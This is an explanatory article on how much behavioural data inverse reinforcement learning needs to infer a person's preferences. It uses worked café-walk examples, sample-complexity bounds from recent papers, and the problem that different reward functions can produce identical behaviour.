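# How much data it takes to infer a person's preferences for theory-of-mind reasoning

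## What is inferred, from what data, and for what purpose

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, wants and intentions, to others. Premack and Woodruff first used the term in 1978, when they asked whether a chimpanzee has this ability, and psychologists later studied it in children and adults, according to the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*. Computer scientists took it up because machines that work among people, such as self-driving cars, have to anticipate what people will do. Theory-of-mind inference means working out a person's goals, beliefs and preferences from their behaviour, to explain what they did or predict what they will do next.

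Preferences only partly explain a person's actions. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of traffic, where predicting other drivers takes some understanding of their goals, beliefs and capabilities. A driver who stays in the wrong lane may want to go that way, may have missed the sign, or may be unable to change lanes. An observer who is wrong about what the driver saw will probably also be wrong about what the driver wants, because both inferences have to explain the same behaviour.

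Jara-Ettinger, in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, suggests that people assume others share most of their beliefs, and look for the few that differ. This default is workable for beliefs, but a similar one is less useful for preferences, because two people can stand on the same corner, see the same two cafés and want different coffee. The observer therefore has to learn at least some of each person's preferences from that person's own behaviour or answers. How much data this takes depends on how complete a description the observer wants. A preference specification is a description of what a person wants that is complete enough to rank outcomes. "She likes good coffee" is not complete enough, because it doesn't specify how far she would walk for it.

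### A short walk, formally described

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act so as to collect the most reward. A woman leaves her office to get coffee. One café is one step to the left of the door, and another is three steps to the right. Her *state* is where she stands, plus anything else that affects the choice, such as which cafés are open. Her *actions* are to step left, step right or go in. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state or action a number, with higher numbers for what she wants more. In this example, it gives −1 for every step and some positive number for a coffee at each café. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *demonstration*, or trajectory, is one recorded sequence of her states and actions, such as door, right, right, right, in.

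Adding a description of how actions change the state makes this a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) also includes a discount factor, which gives rewards less weight the later they come. Discounting hardly matters over three steps, so the arithmetic below ignores it.

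Researchers usually describe each state and action by a list of features φ(s, a) and write the reward as a weighted sum, R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), rather than estimate a separate reward for every state. The woman's street then needs three weights (one for a step and one for each café's coffee), however long the street is. The number of weights affects how many observations are needed, because each weight is an unknown that must be estimated from the data.

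Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from observed behaviour, the reverse of planning, which derives a policy from a reward function. According to Russell, who named the problem, the observer starts with measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if available. The task is to find the reward function that the agent optimises. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms for doing this. The variety of circumstances and the sensory inputs matter even in a case as simple as a street with two cafés.

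Cognitive scientists came to nearly the same problem by studying human judgement. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a method that inverts a model of how people plan to infer the desires and beliefs behind their actions. The method assigns a probability to every candidate explanation instead of choosing one. In principle the candidates can include beliefs, although the models in the 2009 paper assume that the agent sees its whole environment. Jara-Ettinger treats inverse planning and IRL as a single framework, in which the agent's model of the world represents beliefs and the reward function represents desires. This mapping is loose because, by his account, some researchers interpret a reward function as a goal, some as a desire, and some as an intention tied to one context.

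### From one choice to a preference

To invert a model of planning, the observer needs one that tolerates mistakes. If people always took the best option, a single odd choice would rule out every hypothesis that failed to predict it. The usual remedy is the noisy-choice rule, also called the softmax or Boltzmann rule:

$$P(\text{option}) = \frac{\exp(U(\text{option})/\beta)}{\sum_{j} \exp(U(j)/\beta)}$$

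U is the utility of an option, meaning the total reward the person can expect from it, and the sum covers all the options open to her. The temperature β sets how noisy her choices are. When it is near zero, she almost always takes the best option, and when it is very high, she chooses almost at random. Baker and colleagues (who write β) and Ruiz-Serra and Harré (who write α) instead multiply the utility by the inverse of the temperature, so a high value in their formulas means little noise.

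Bayes' rule then turns a choice into a belief about preferences:

$$P(\text{preferences} \mid \text{choice}) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid \text{preferences}) \times P(\text{preferences})$$

The last factor is the prior, which is what the observer assumes about the person before seeing any of her data. With two hypotheses, the calculation is easier in odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the choice's probabilities under the two hypotheses.

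In this case, the woman walks to the far café, and β is 1. The near café's coffee is worth v to her, and the far café's may be worth either v + 4 or v.

| Hypothesis | Utility of the near café | Utility of the far café | Probability that she walks to the far one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the far café 4 more | v − 1 | v + 4 − 3 = v + 1 | 0.88 |
| Values both equally | v − 1 | v − 3 | 0.12 |

The ratio of 0.88 to 0.12 is e², about 7.4. An observer who began with even odds now has odds of 7.4 to 1 that she prefers the far café, which is a large shift from one walk. Because v cancels out, the walk gives no information about how much she likes coffee itself, an example of a general limit on what choices can reveal.

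The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the temperature β, which is the observer's assumption about how careless the walker is. For this walk the ratio is exp(2/β), so doubling β lowers it from 7.4 to 2.7, and halving β raises it to 55.

### If she did not know about the near café

Both hypotheses assume that she knew she had a choice. If she has never noticed the café on the left and is going for coffee, she can only head right. The walk then has probability 1 whatever she thinks of the coffee there, so the observer learns nothing about her taste.

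Even a small chance that she is unaware of the nearer café weakens the evidence that she prefers the far one. If that chance is one in ten, independent of her taste, the odds that she prefers the far café are 4.3 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. If it is one in three, they are 2.2 to 1. Watching her repeat the same walk doesn't help much. Two walks would give odds of 55 to 1 if she certainly knew both cafés, but they give 7.1 to 1 if there is a one-in-ten chance that she doesn't. After ten identical walks, the odds fall to 3.5 to 1. This is because a woman who knew both cafés and preferred the far one would still turn left about one time in eight at β = 1, so someone who never does has probably not noticed what is there (assuming that she does not find out in the meantime).

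*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a grocery shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can holds tuna. An observer who already has reason to believe that Ben hates anchovies will lean towards the second explanation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, 2015) presents an algorithm that allows for false beliefs and for inconsistency over time, and infers both along with the preferences.

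In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) isolate the effect of what the person can see. Their system watches someone walk through a set of rooms with three restaurants, where only certain rooms give a view of whether a restaurant is open. The walker heads towards the Japanese restaurant, gets close enough to see it, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. The walker takes this same path in two versions of the scenario. In one, the Japanese restaurant is closed, so turning back is no evidence against a taste for Japanese food. In the other, it is open and the walker has chosen not to eat there. The system, which combined Bayesian updating with a language model, started with 20 hypotheses at 5% each. It ended up assigning 48.4% to "Japanese first, then Chinese, then Mexican" when the restaurant was closed,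 and 0.3% when it was open. Since the path was the same, the whole difference comes from what the walker saw, which is why Russell's list includes the agent's sensory inputs.

### What counts as one observation

Claims about how much data a method needs are hard to compare until one knows what counts as a data point in each. The café walk, for example, is one demonstration with three steps, which readers may be tempted to count as three data points.

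Some steps are much more informative than others. The calculation above treated the walk as a single decision. Suppose instead that the noise enters at every step, so that she keeps weighing whether to go on or turn round. The first step to the right then favours the hypothesis that she prefers the far café by 7.4 to 1, as before, and the second favours it by about 1.8 to 1. The third adds no evidence, because one step short of the far café, carrying on is better than turning back by the same 2 units whether or not she prefers its coffee. The whole walk gives 13 to 1, whereas three separate decisions like the first would give about 400 to 1. Gelpí and colleagues measured similar unevenness in their task. With the Japanese restaurant closed, the system's beliefs moved by 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the most informative step, and by 0.30 at the next most informative.

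A comparison is a person's single judgement that one option is better than another. The noisy-choice rule applies unchanged, with two options in the sum. Suppose we ask the woman which coffee she would choose if both cafés were next door. With β again at 1, she answers "the far one's" with probability 0.98 if she values it 4 more and 0.5 if she values both equally, so that answer favours the first possibility by about 2 to 1. This is weaker evidence than her walk, because she had to walk two extra steps but answering took no effort. However, the question mentions both cafés, so we no longer have to worry that she was unaware of one.

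Answers to open questions can reveal even more. A person's answer to "Did you know there is a café on the left?" settles whether she knew about the café, which ten walks could not. An explanation such as "I go there because my friend works nearby" is evidence about choices that no observer has seen her make. But such answers depend on how well she knows herself and how willing she is to share what she knows. Dafoe and colleagues doubt that people can completely state their preferences about broad matters, point out that people may lack conscious access to them, and add that someone whose interests conflict with the listener's has a reason to misreport. Their survey of data used for preference learning also mentions examples of goal states, where the person shows the finished result but not how to reach it.

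In 2019 Jara-Ettinger reported that the best IRL systems built on deep learning needed 32 million training examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant would have to receive almost 175,000 labelled episodes a day to see that many by the same age. The systems need these examples to learn how to infer goals in general. Once trained, they may need very few observations of each new person.

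### Prediction in the same setting, in a new one, and the reward itself

How much data is enough also depends on what the estimate is for. The least demanding use is to predict what a person will do in a setting where the observer has already watched her. Following Baker and colleagues, the observer averages the predictions of the hypotheses, weighting each by its probability after the first walk. If the woman knows both cafés, this gives a chance of 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79%, that she turns right again at her office door tomorrow. If she has never noticed the café on the left, the chance is 100%. An observer who cannot tell these two cases apart can still predict her turns fairly well. A tally of her past left and right turns would eventually work too, without any theory of her mind. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm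 that learns a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

Then someone puts up a sign for the café on the left. If the woman already knew about the café, the forecast stays at 79%. If she did not, her earlier walk was no evidence of taste, and the forecast drops to 50%. Two explanations that were nearly interchangeable in the old setting now give different predictions, and the tally doesn't help. Inferring causes appeals to people because it lets them predict behavior in new settings. An early paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), uses an inferred goal to predict what an agent will do in new situations or when its constraints change. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct,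 robust, and transferable definition of the task".

That is true only if the reward is assigned to the right things. De Font-Reaulx describes Miriam, who gets a flu shot. A learner that sees only the choice may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding to her, and it will predict her choices well as long as her circumstances stay the same. But she wants the shot because it lowers her chance of flu. If she turned out to be immune already, the shot would be worth almost nothing to her, but the learner would still predict that she gets one. Jara-Ettinger makes the same point with coffee. The 4 extra units may stand for the taste, the company of friends, or both, and actions alone do not show how many sources of reward there are. If the friends move away, a single number for "the far café" will not reliably predict where the person goes next.

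Recovering the reward itself takes the most data, but some uses require it. An assistant that fetches the woman's coffee has to know how long a wait the better coffee is worth to her. Suppose the question is whether she values the far café 4 units more than the near one or 10 units more. The walk she has already taken is weak evidence, because she would very probably have made it either way (with probability 0.88 if the difference is 4 and 0.9997 if it is 10). The likelihood ratio is only 1.13 to 1, and it would take 24 such walks to reach 20 to 1. One choice with the far café seven steps further away than the near one, instead of two, would be enough, because she would make that walk with probability 0.95 if the difference is 10 and 0.05 if it is 4. Someone who only wants to predict which way she will turn tomorrow doesn't need to distinguish 4 from 10.

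Even a well-chosen series of walks reveals only a person's preferences about cafés. De Font-Reaulx gives the example that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. He argues that most of what people care about is like this, so learning all of a person's preferences requires predicting many of them from the few that behaviour reveals. Statistical methods can do this for music, where a streaming service has millions of other listeners to compare. He thinks they will work poorly for preferences that depend on the details of one person's life, because they need very large amounts of data and the relevant precedents may not exist.

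## How the data requirement grows when one person is learned from scratch

Estimating even one number can take a lot of data. Suppose an observer knows the street and wants to estimate only the woman's gain from choosing the far café, which is how much more it is worth to her than the near one after accounting for the extra walking. In the example, this gain is 2 units, and at β = 1 she goes to the far café with probability p = 0.88. The standard error of the estimated gain after n walks is about β/√(np(1 − p)). After 100 walks, it is about 0.3.

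Now let the gain be 8 units. She almost never goes to the near café, so her behaviour is easier to predict, but the observer needs about 31,000 walks to measure the gain as accurately as a hundred walks would for a gain of 2. This is because the observer learns the size of a preference mainly from the exceptions, her trips to the near café, and 31,000 walks include only about ten of them, roughly as many as the twelve in a hundred walks when the gain is 2. More choice noise can therefore make a preference either easier or harder to measure. Doubling β roughly doubles the number of walks needed for the gain of 2, but cuts the number for the gain of 8 from 31,000 to about 2,400.

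Preferences about rare situations take more data to learn for a similar reason. If she hates getting wet and it rains on one day in a hundred, only one walk in a hundred gives any evidence of it. The observer then needs about a hundred times as many walks as in a city where it rains every day.

A complete preference specification contains many such numbers, and a learner that starts from scratch may also have to learn how the environment responds to the person's actions. How quickly the data requirement grows depends on what the learner can assume.

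### A separate reward for every situation

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) analyses a learner that makes almost no assumptions. The person faces a task of H steps, with S possible states and A possible actions. Each combination of state, action and step has its own reward, and knowing one of these H × S × A rewards doesn't help the learner infer the others. The learner also has no reward features and no model of how actions change the state.

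With so little structure, a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour at all, since every action is then as good as every other. Metelli and colleagues therefore estimate the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function with values between −1 and 1 that makes the person's behaviour optimal. An explicit formula describes its members:

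$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - L_h(s,a)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{she never takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h]$$

Here p_h(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ at step h. V_h(s) is the total reward still to come from state s, and L_h(s, a), which cannot be negative, is what she would lose by taking an action that she avoids. Any choice of V and L that keeps the rewards between −1 and 1 gives a reward function that explains her behaviour. (Which of them is really hers is a separate problem, and more data of the same kind does not solve it.)

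So the learner only needs to use the data to find the transition probabilities p and which actions she ever takes. How often she takes them doesn't matter, because in this model she never makes a mistake, so anything she does even once must be among her best options.

The learner's estimate is accurate to within ε if every reward function in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε at every state, action and step, and vice versa. It must reach this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ. Metelli and colleagues proved that on the hardest problems any such learner needs, on average, a number of samples at least proportional to

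$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

For each sample, the learner chooses a state, an action and a step. It receives a next state drawn from the environment and an action that the person would take in the chosen state at that step. Nobody can observe a real person this way. The learner would need a simulator and the ability to query the person about any state at any step, which is much more access than it would get by watching her everyday behavior.

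The formula includes S × A because any pair of state and action may have unusual consequences, so the learner has to test them all. If the environment can change from step to step, the learner has to repeat these tests at each of the H steps, which adds one factor of H. (If it cannot, H² replaces H³.) The other two factors of H appear because a wrong transition probability distorts the value of up to H later steps. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so offsetting a distortion of size H takes H² times as many. For the same reason, reducing the error to ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε².

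The S inside the brackets arises because the feasible set includes reward functions that favour any selection of next states, and the learner has to be right about all of them. It therefore must estimate the whole distribution over S next states, whereas a single known reward function would require only one average.

For a modest problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 41 million samples. The first factor is 10³ × 100 × 4 = 400,000, and the bracket is 3 + 100 = 103. An error of 1 is a lenient standard, since it is half the range of possible rewards. Halving ε would quadruple the number of samples.

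The figure of 41 million illustrates how the formula behaves and is not a proven minimum. The theorem requires ε ≤ 1/64, δ ≤ 1/32 and at least 12 steps, and it leaves out a constant. In the proof, the part that grows with S² carries a factor of 1/5,120 (for tasks of 131 steps or more), which would reduce 41 million to about 8,000. Metelli and colleagues analysed an algorithm that samples every state, action and step equally often. Their guarantee for it does cover this example, and the algorithm stops after at most about 6.5 billion samples. The growth rates are more reliable than these totals because the upper and lower bounds agree on them up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of states nearly quadruples the requirement, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight.

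### The cost of the environment and the cost of the person

All 41 million go toward learning how the environment works, because the theorem assumes that the learner already knows the person's policy.

Metelli and colleagues also considered the reverse case, where the learner knows the environment but not the person. If she always does the same thing in a given state at a given step, the learner asks once about each, which takes 1,000 queries in the example (or 100, if she behaves the same way at every step). If she varies between equally good actions, the learner has to keep asking until it has seen the rarest of them. When each action that she uses has a probability of at least π_min, the number of queries in the hardest cases is at least

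$$\frac{S H \log(1/\delta)}{8 \log\left(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\right)}$$

This comes to about 3,600 queries if the probability of her rarest action, π_min, is 10%, and about 37,000 if it is 1%. The number grows without limit as π_min approaches zero. This theorem has an explicit constant and covers the example's 100 states, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, although it requires ε ≤ 1/2.

An observer who already knows the environment, as most people roughly know how streets and shops work, therefore doesn't need most of this data. A researcher who studies many people in one environment has to learn its transitions only once. But a thousand questions is still a lot to ask one person about a world with 100 states, and the answers only narrow her reward function to a set of possible ones.

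### A fixed list of reward weights

The learner needs much less data when it knows the environment and which features matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) studied this case in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is a weighted sum of d features, and only the weights are unknown. The learner infers them from n complete demonstrations by a person who chooses noisily with temperature β.

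If every action has a certain outcome (deterministic dynamics), a whole demonstration τ follows the noisy-choice rule, with all possible routes as the options:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \phi(\tau)}{\beta}\right)$$

φ(τ) is the total of each feature over the route, such as the number of steps walked and coffees bought. The learner looks for weights that would make the predicted average of these totals equal to the average it has observed. An average over n demonstrations has a squared error proportional to 1/n, and the weights inherit this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, once n is large enough, the squared error of the weights falls as βd/n. Earlier guarantees were weaker. They promised an error that shrinks only as 1/√n and grows with the square of the task's length, so halving it would take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

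The squared error here counts a mistake in a weight only as far as that weight affects the person's behaviour. If it rarely rains, a large mistake about how much she minds getting wet adds very little to the error. The guarantee therefore doesn't require her to visit every state, but it also gives little assurance about weights she has rarely had occasion to reveal.

A lower bound shows that no other method would do fundamentally better. Even if the learner knows in advance that the weights lie in some small region, for large enough n any estimator has at least an even chance of a squared error of cβd/n or more for some weights in that region. The upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors when the model is correct and the dynamics are deterministic. The constant c in the proof is only about 1/6,900, so the bound confirms that the data requirement grows with d but does not give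 an exact number of demonstrations. The bound also requires large n, so it does not apply when there are few demonstrations, which is when a good prior is most useful.

### The d/(2n) rule

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted distributions of demonstrations is a more useful measure for predicting behaviour. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one, averaged over what the person does, and it is zero when the prediction is perfect. Three results in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's paper together imply an approximate rule for it.

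The learner minimises a loss, which measures how much more reward the best noisy behaviour would collect under the candidate weights than the demonstrations did. By classical statistics, for large n the estimated weights exceed the smallest possible expected loss by an average of

$$\text{excess loss} \approx \frac{d_\star}{2n}, \qquad d_\star = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma H^{-1})$$

Σ is the covariance of the feature totals across demonstrations. The matrix H (not the number of steps now) is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. If the model is correct and the dynamics are deterministic, Σ equals βH, so d⋆ is simply βd. The excess loss is also β times the KL divergence. Dividing by β gives

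$$\text{KL divergence} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta d}{2n} = \frac{d}{2n}$$

The temperature, which sets how noisy the person's choices are, cancels out of the data requirement. Noisier choices can make the weights harder to estimate, but they also make behaviour less sensitive to errors in the weights. The length of the task drops out too, because each demonstration counts as one choice among whole routes, however many steps it has.

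A divergence of 0.05 is a reasonable target. It is about the divergence between a true probability of 88% and a forecast of 75%, and it guarantees that the predicted probability of every event in the demonstration is within 16 percentage points of the true probability. Reaching this target takes ten demonstrations per weight.

| Reward weights | Demonstrations for a divergence of 0.05 | Time at one a day | Demonstrations for a divergence of 0.01 |
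|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 7 weeks | 250 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 27 years | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million | 27,000 years | 50 million |

Five weights might describe how someone trades off distance, price and a few other things on the way to a café. A model can easily have a thousand weights if its features come from a pretrained neural network, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention as one source of features. Learning that many weights by watching one person is impractical, unless other people's data can reduce the number needed to describe her.

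### When the rule fails

The rule describes the limit of many demonstrations, and the theorem behind it requires a minimum n. This minimum rises with d and is larger when the demonstrations reveal little about some combination of weights. For example, there is a 97% chance that the woman with a gain of 8 units never goes to the near café in 100 walks. If she never does, the best-fitting estimate is the largest gain the learner allows, and reaching the standard error of 0.3 would take far more walks.

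Random outcomes raise the data requirement. Suppose one feature is the time she spends waiting at traffic lights. Her total then depends on luck as well as her choices, and a learner that matches averages will count some of that luck as preference. In the formula, d⋆ becomes βd plus a term for the variance due to chance. Fitting the probabilities of her actions directly, by maximum likelihood, should in principle avoid this extra term. But when outcomes are random, that fitting problem can have misleading local optima, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and fast enough to run.

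If the features leave out something she cares about, or she doesn't choose by the noisy-choice rule, no weights reproduce her behaviour exactly. More demonstrations still lead quickly to the best weights available, but the divergence levels off above zero.

The theorem also treats the demonstrations as independent draws from one fixed policy. Someone who tires of a café, or learns halfway through the month that another exists, breaks this assumption. It is hard to believe that a person's policy would stay fixed for the 27 years that the table gives for a thousand weights. The results are purely theoretical, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say empirical work is needed to find out how they carry over to practical problems.

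### Why 41 million and 50 do not conflict

The two analyses use similar words for different tasks, but their errors shrink at the same rate as the number of samples, n, grows. Metelli and colleagues give the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε, which scales as 1/ε², so the error falls as 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give the squared error, which falls as 1/n.

The d/(2n) rule helps explain the gap. In the problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, giving every combination of state, action and step its own weight makes 4,000 weights. Only 3,000 directions among them can affect behaviour, because a policy has 3 free probabilities in each of 100 states at each of 10 steps. For a divergence of 0.05, the rule gives at most 30,000 demonstrations, or 300,000 individual steps. Reducing the unknowns from 3,000 to five lowers that limit to 50 demonstrations.

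The rest of the gap to 41 million arises because the learner doesn't know the environment and its answer must meet a stricter standard. An unknown environment of this size has 396,000 free transition probabilities, which the d/(2n) rule assumes are known. Metelli and colleagues also require accuracy at every state, including those the person would never enter, and for every reward function in the feasible set, although a forecast of her behaviour can be excellent without any of this.

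The number of trajectories needed also depends on the goal. Metelli and colleagues describe a lower bound by Komanduru and Honorio (2021) for picking out one reward function from a finite collection when there are two actions. The bound is proportional to S log S, where S is the number of states. For 100 states, S log S is about 460. Metelli and colleagues also cite Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for matching an expert's performance, where the number of trajectories grows with the number of features rather than states.

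### Copying the behaviour instead

Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to the recorded choices by supervised learning, without inferring a reward function or needing a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses more knowledge, but it needs fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning only under certain conditions.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities has a matching class of reward functions, in which the reward of each action is β times the logarithm of its probability. IRL with those rewards gives the same answer as cloning from the same data. They also cite a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues showing that cloning has the same d/n rate when a policy has d parameters in a suitable linear form. Inferring a reward therefore doesn't save data by itself, but it can when a person's wants take fewer numbers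 to describe than her actions.

In wayfinding, inferring a person's preferences often takes less data than copying her choices. In a city with 10,000 corners and three ways to go at each, a table of someone's choices on the way to one destination has 20,000 free probabilities. At ten demonstrations per parameter, copying her would take 200,000 trips. If she is really trading off distance, hills, traffic, noise and shade, a learner that has a map and can plan routes would need only 50 trips to infer the five weights. Cloning can work better when the person's policy is simple. Someone who turns right at every corner out of habit has a policy that cloning would learn quickly, but there may be no weights on distance and shade that reproduce it, and IRL would then return only the closest fit.

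IRL also has an advantage when the aim is to act well by the person's own standards and her reward function really is a weighted sum of the known features. The learner then only needs to match her average feature totals, not predict her exact routes. But IRL has to work out the best behaviour for one candidate reward after another. Metelli and colleagues point out that published sample counts often leave out this computation by assuming that the environment is known or that a separate reinforcement learning algorithm does the planning.

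### Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning

IRL seems harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward function is given, because the learner has to characterise every reward function that fits the behaviour. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the two under more realistic conditions than a simulator in which the learner can query the person at any time. In their offline setting, the learner has only a fixed set of recorded episodes. Each step comes with either an action the person would take there or a label for whether she would ever take the recorded action.

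They also use a less strict measure of error. It compares the total reward that a behaviour yields under the true and estimated reward functions, averaged over only the states that the behaviour reaches. By design, their algorithm underestimates rewards where data are scarce, which keeps anyone who plans with its estimates from pursuing rewards that may not exist.

For small ε, the number of episodes that suffices is of the order of

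$$\frac{H^4 S\, C^\star \log N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

C⋆ measures how well the records cover the behaviour to be evaluated. It averages, over situations, how many times more often that behaviour reaches a situation than the recorded behaviour did. If the records come mostly from sunny days and the question is about rainy ones, C⋆ is large. If they contain no rain, C⋆ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The term log N grows with the number of candidate reward functions the learner has to get right at once. It is small for a short list of candidates and roughly S for the full set.

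Apart from log N, this is close to the known rate for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" in this setting. But log N can multiply the data requirement by up to S. When the records are complete demonstrations by the person and the aim is to evaluate her own behaviour, H³ replaces H⁴ and C⋆ is 1. In that case, with 100 states, 10 steps and an error of one unit in total reward, the formula gives about 100,000 episodes for a few candidate reward functions and about 10 million for the full set, before constants and logarithmic factors. The extra factor has the same source as the S in Metelli and colleagues' bracket, since in both cases the learner has to be ready for any reward function.

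It is unclear whether that extra factor is always necessary. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that replaces it with the smaller of S and A. If there are at least as many actions as states, the two bounds agree except for powers of H and logarithms. With 100 states and 4 actions, this factor alone makes the upper bound about 25 times larger than the lower bound. The online setting, where the learner can explore, has a similar gap. In that setting, A replaces C⋆ because a learner that chooses where to go can get the coverage that fixed records may lack.

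Here too, the learner may wrongly conclude that the person rejects actions she takes very rarely. If the records show only her actions, the guarantee requires each action she uses to have a probability of at least Δ, and it adds a term proportional to 1/Δ to the data requirement. That term grows only as 1/ε, so it makes up a smaller share of the requirement as the accuracy target gets stricter. It disappears if someone labels each recorded action as one she would or would not take.

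## What more data cannot settle

An estimate of a person's preferences can stay wrong even with more data, which normally improves estimates. This can happen for two reasons, both easy to mistake for a shortage of data. First, several reward functions may produce exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish them. Second, behaviour also depends on what a person believes and how well she plans, so a learner that misjudges either will infer the wrong preferences.

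### Different wants, same walk

Suppose two streets lead from the woman's office. The left one runs to a park, where a path goes on to a café. The right one climbs a steep hill straight to the same café. This gives three states (office, park and café) and four actions. Here are three reward functions for them.

| Action | A: coffee lover | B: park lover | C: constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left street, office to park | −1 | −6 | 1 |
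| Path, park to café | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| Steep street, office to café | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Drink coffee | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total through the park | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total up the hill | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three make the park route worth 1 unit more, so at β = 1 they all predict that she takes it 73% of the time. Even ten thousand walks would not favour one over another, although the three attribute very different preferences to her. In A, she puts up with walking because she wants coffee. In B, she can't stand the left street but enjoys the park. In C, she likes everything equally and so prefers the longer outing.

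B and C come from A by *potential-based shaping*, which gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of every action. (With discounting, Φ(next state) is multiplied by the discount factor.) For B, the potential is −5 in the park and 0 elsewhere, so she loses 5 units when she enters the park and gets them back when she leaves. For C, it is 2 in the park and 4 at the café. The intermediate potentials cancel along any route, so all routes with the same start and end gain or lose the same amount, whatever potentials the observer picks.

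Rescaling is a milder problem because it doesn't change how the rewards rank outcomes. If every reward were ten times as large and β were 10 instead of 1, all the probabilities would stay the same, so a learner that doesn't know β cannot find the scale of the rewards.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open when the learner knows the environment, the temperature and the probability of every action. A reward function fits if and only if it has the form

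$$R(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and p gives the probability of each next state. V(s) is the value to her of being in state s, including everything still to come. Her behaviour determines the first term but doesn't constrain V, which can be any function of the state, so one number per state is free. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards, and perfect knowledge of her behaviour in effect determines 300 of them. The other 100 stay undetermined however long the observer watches. On the street with the park, a single observed probability is the only constraint on four rewards, so three numbers are free.

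### When the street changes

None of this matters to someone who only wants to forecast her walks on the same streets. But the forecasts for A, B and C differ if the city builds a footbridge that takes the left street straight to the café, bypassing the park. A's total for the left street becomes −1 + 5 = 4, against 2 for the hill, so she should turn left 88% of the time. B should turn left only 5% of the time, because the left street no longer leads to anything she values. For C the two routes are now equally long, so she should turn left 50% of the time.

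The forecasts differ because each of the three reward functions splits the value of turning left differently between the street itself and the place it leads to. While the street led to the park, only the sum of the two mattered. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping, which adds an amount to the reward, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, provided that amount depends on where each step really leads. If B's extra −5 belonged to arriving in the park, it would disappear with the footbridge. But a learner that has only seen the left street lead to the park may just as well attach the −5 to the street.

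The footbridge exposes the problem but also helps to solve it. If the woman turns left on the day it opens, that one walk favours A over B by 19 to 1. If A is true, it takes about nine walks on average to favour A over C by 20 to 1.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a person has the same reward function in two environments that differ enough, her behaviour in both determines it up to an added constant. Her behaviour under two different discount factors can also determine it, though an observer has no obvious way to change a person's discount factor. They contrast their result with earlier work by Amin, Jiang and Singh on repeated IRL, where the observer sees the person in several suitably chosen environments. That work recovers a reward that depends only on the state, up to a shift and a scale. The scale stays unknown because the person is assumed to act optimally,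 without noise, so her choices don't show how strongly she prefers one thing to another.

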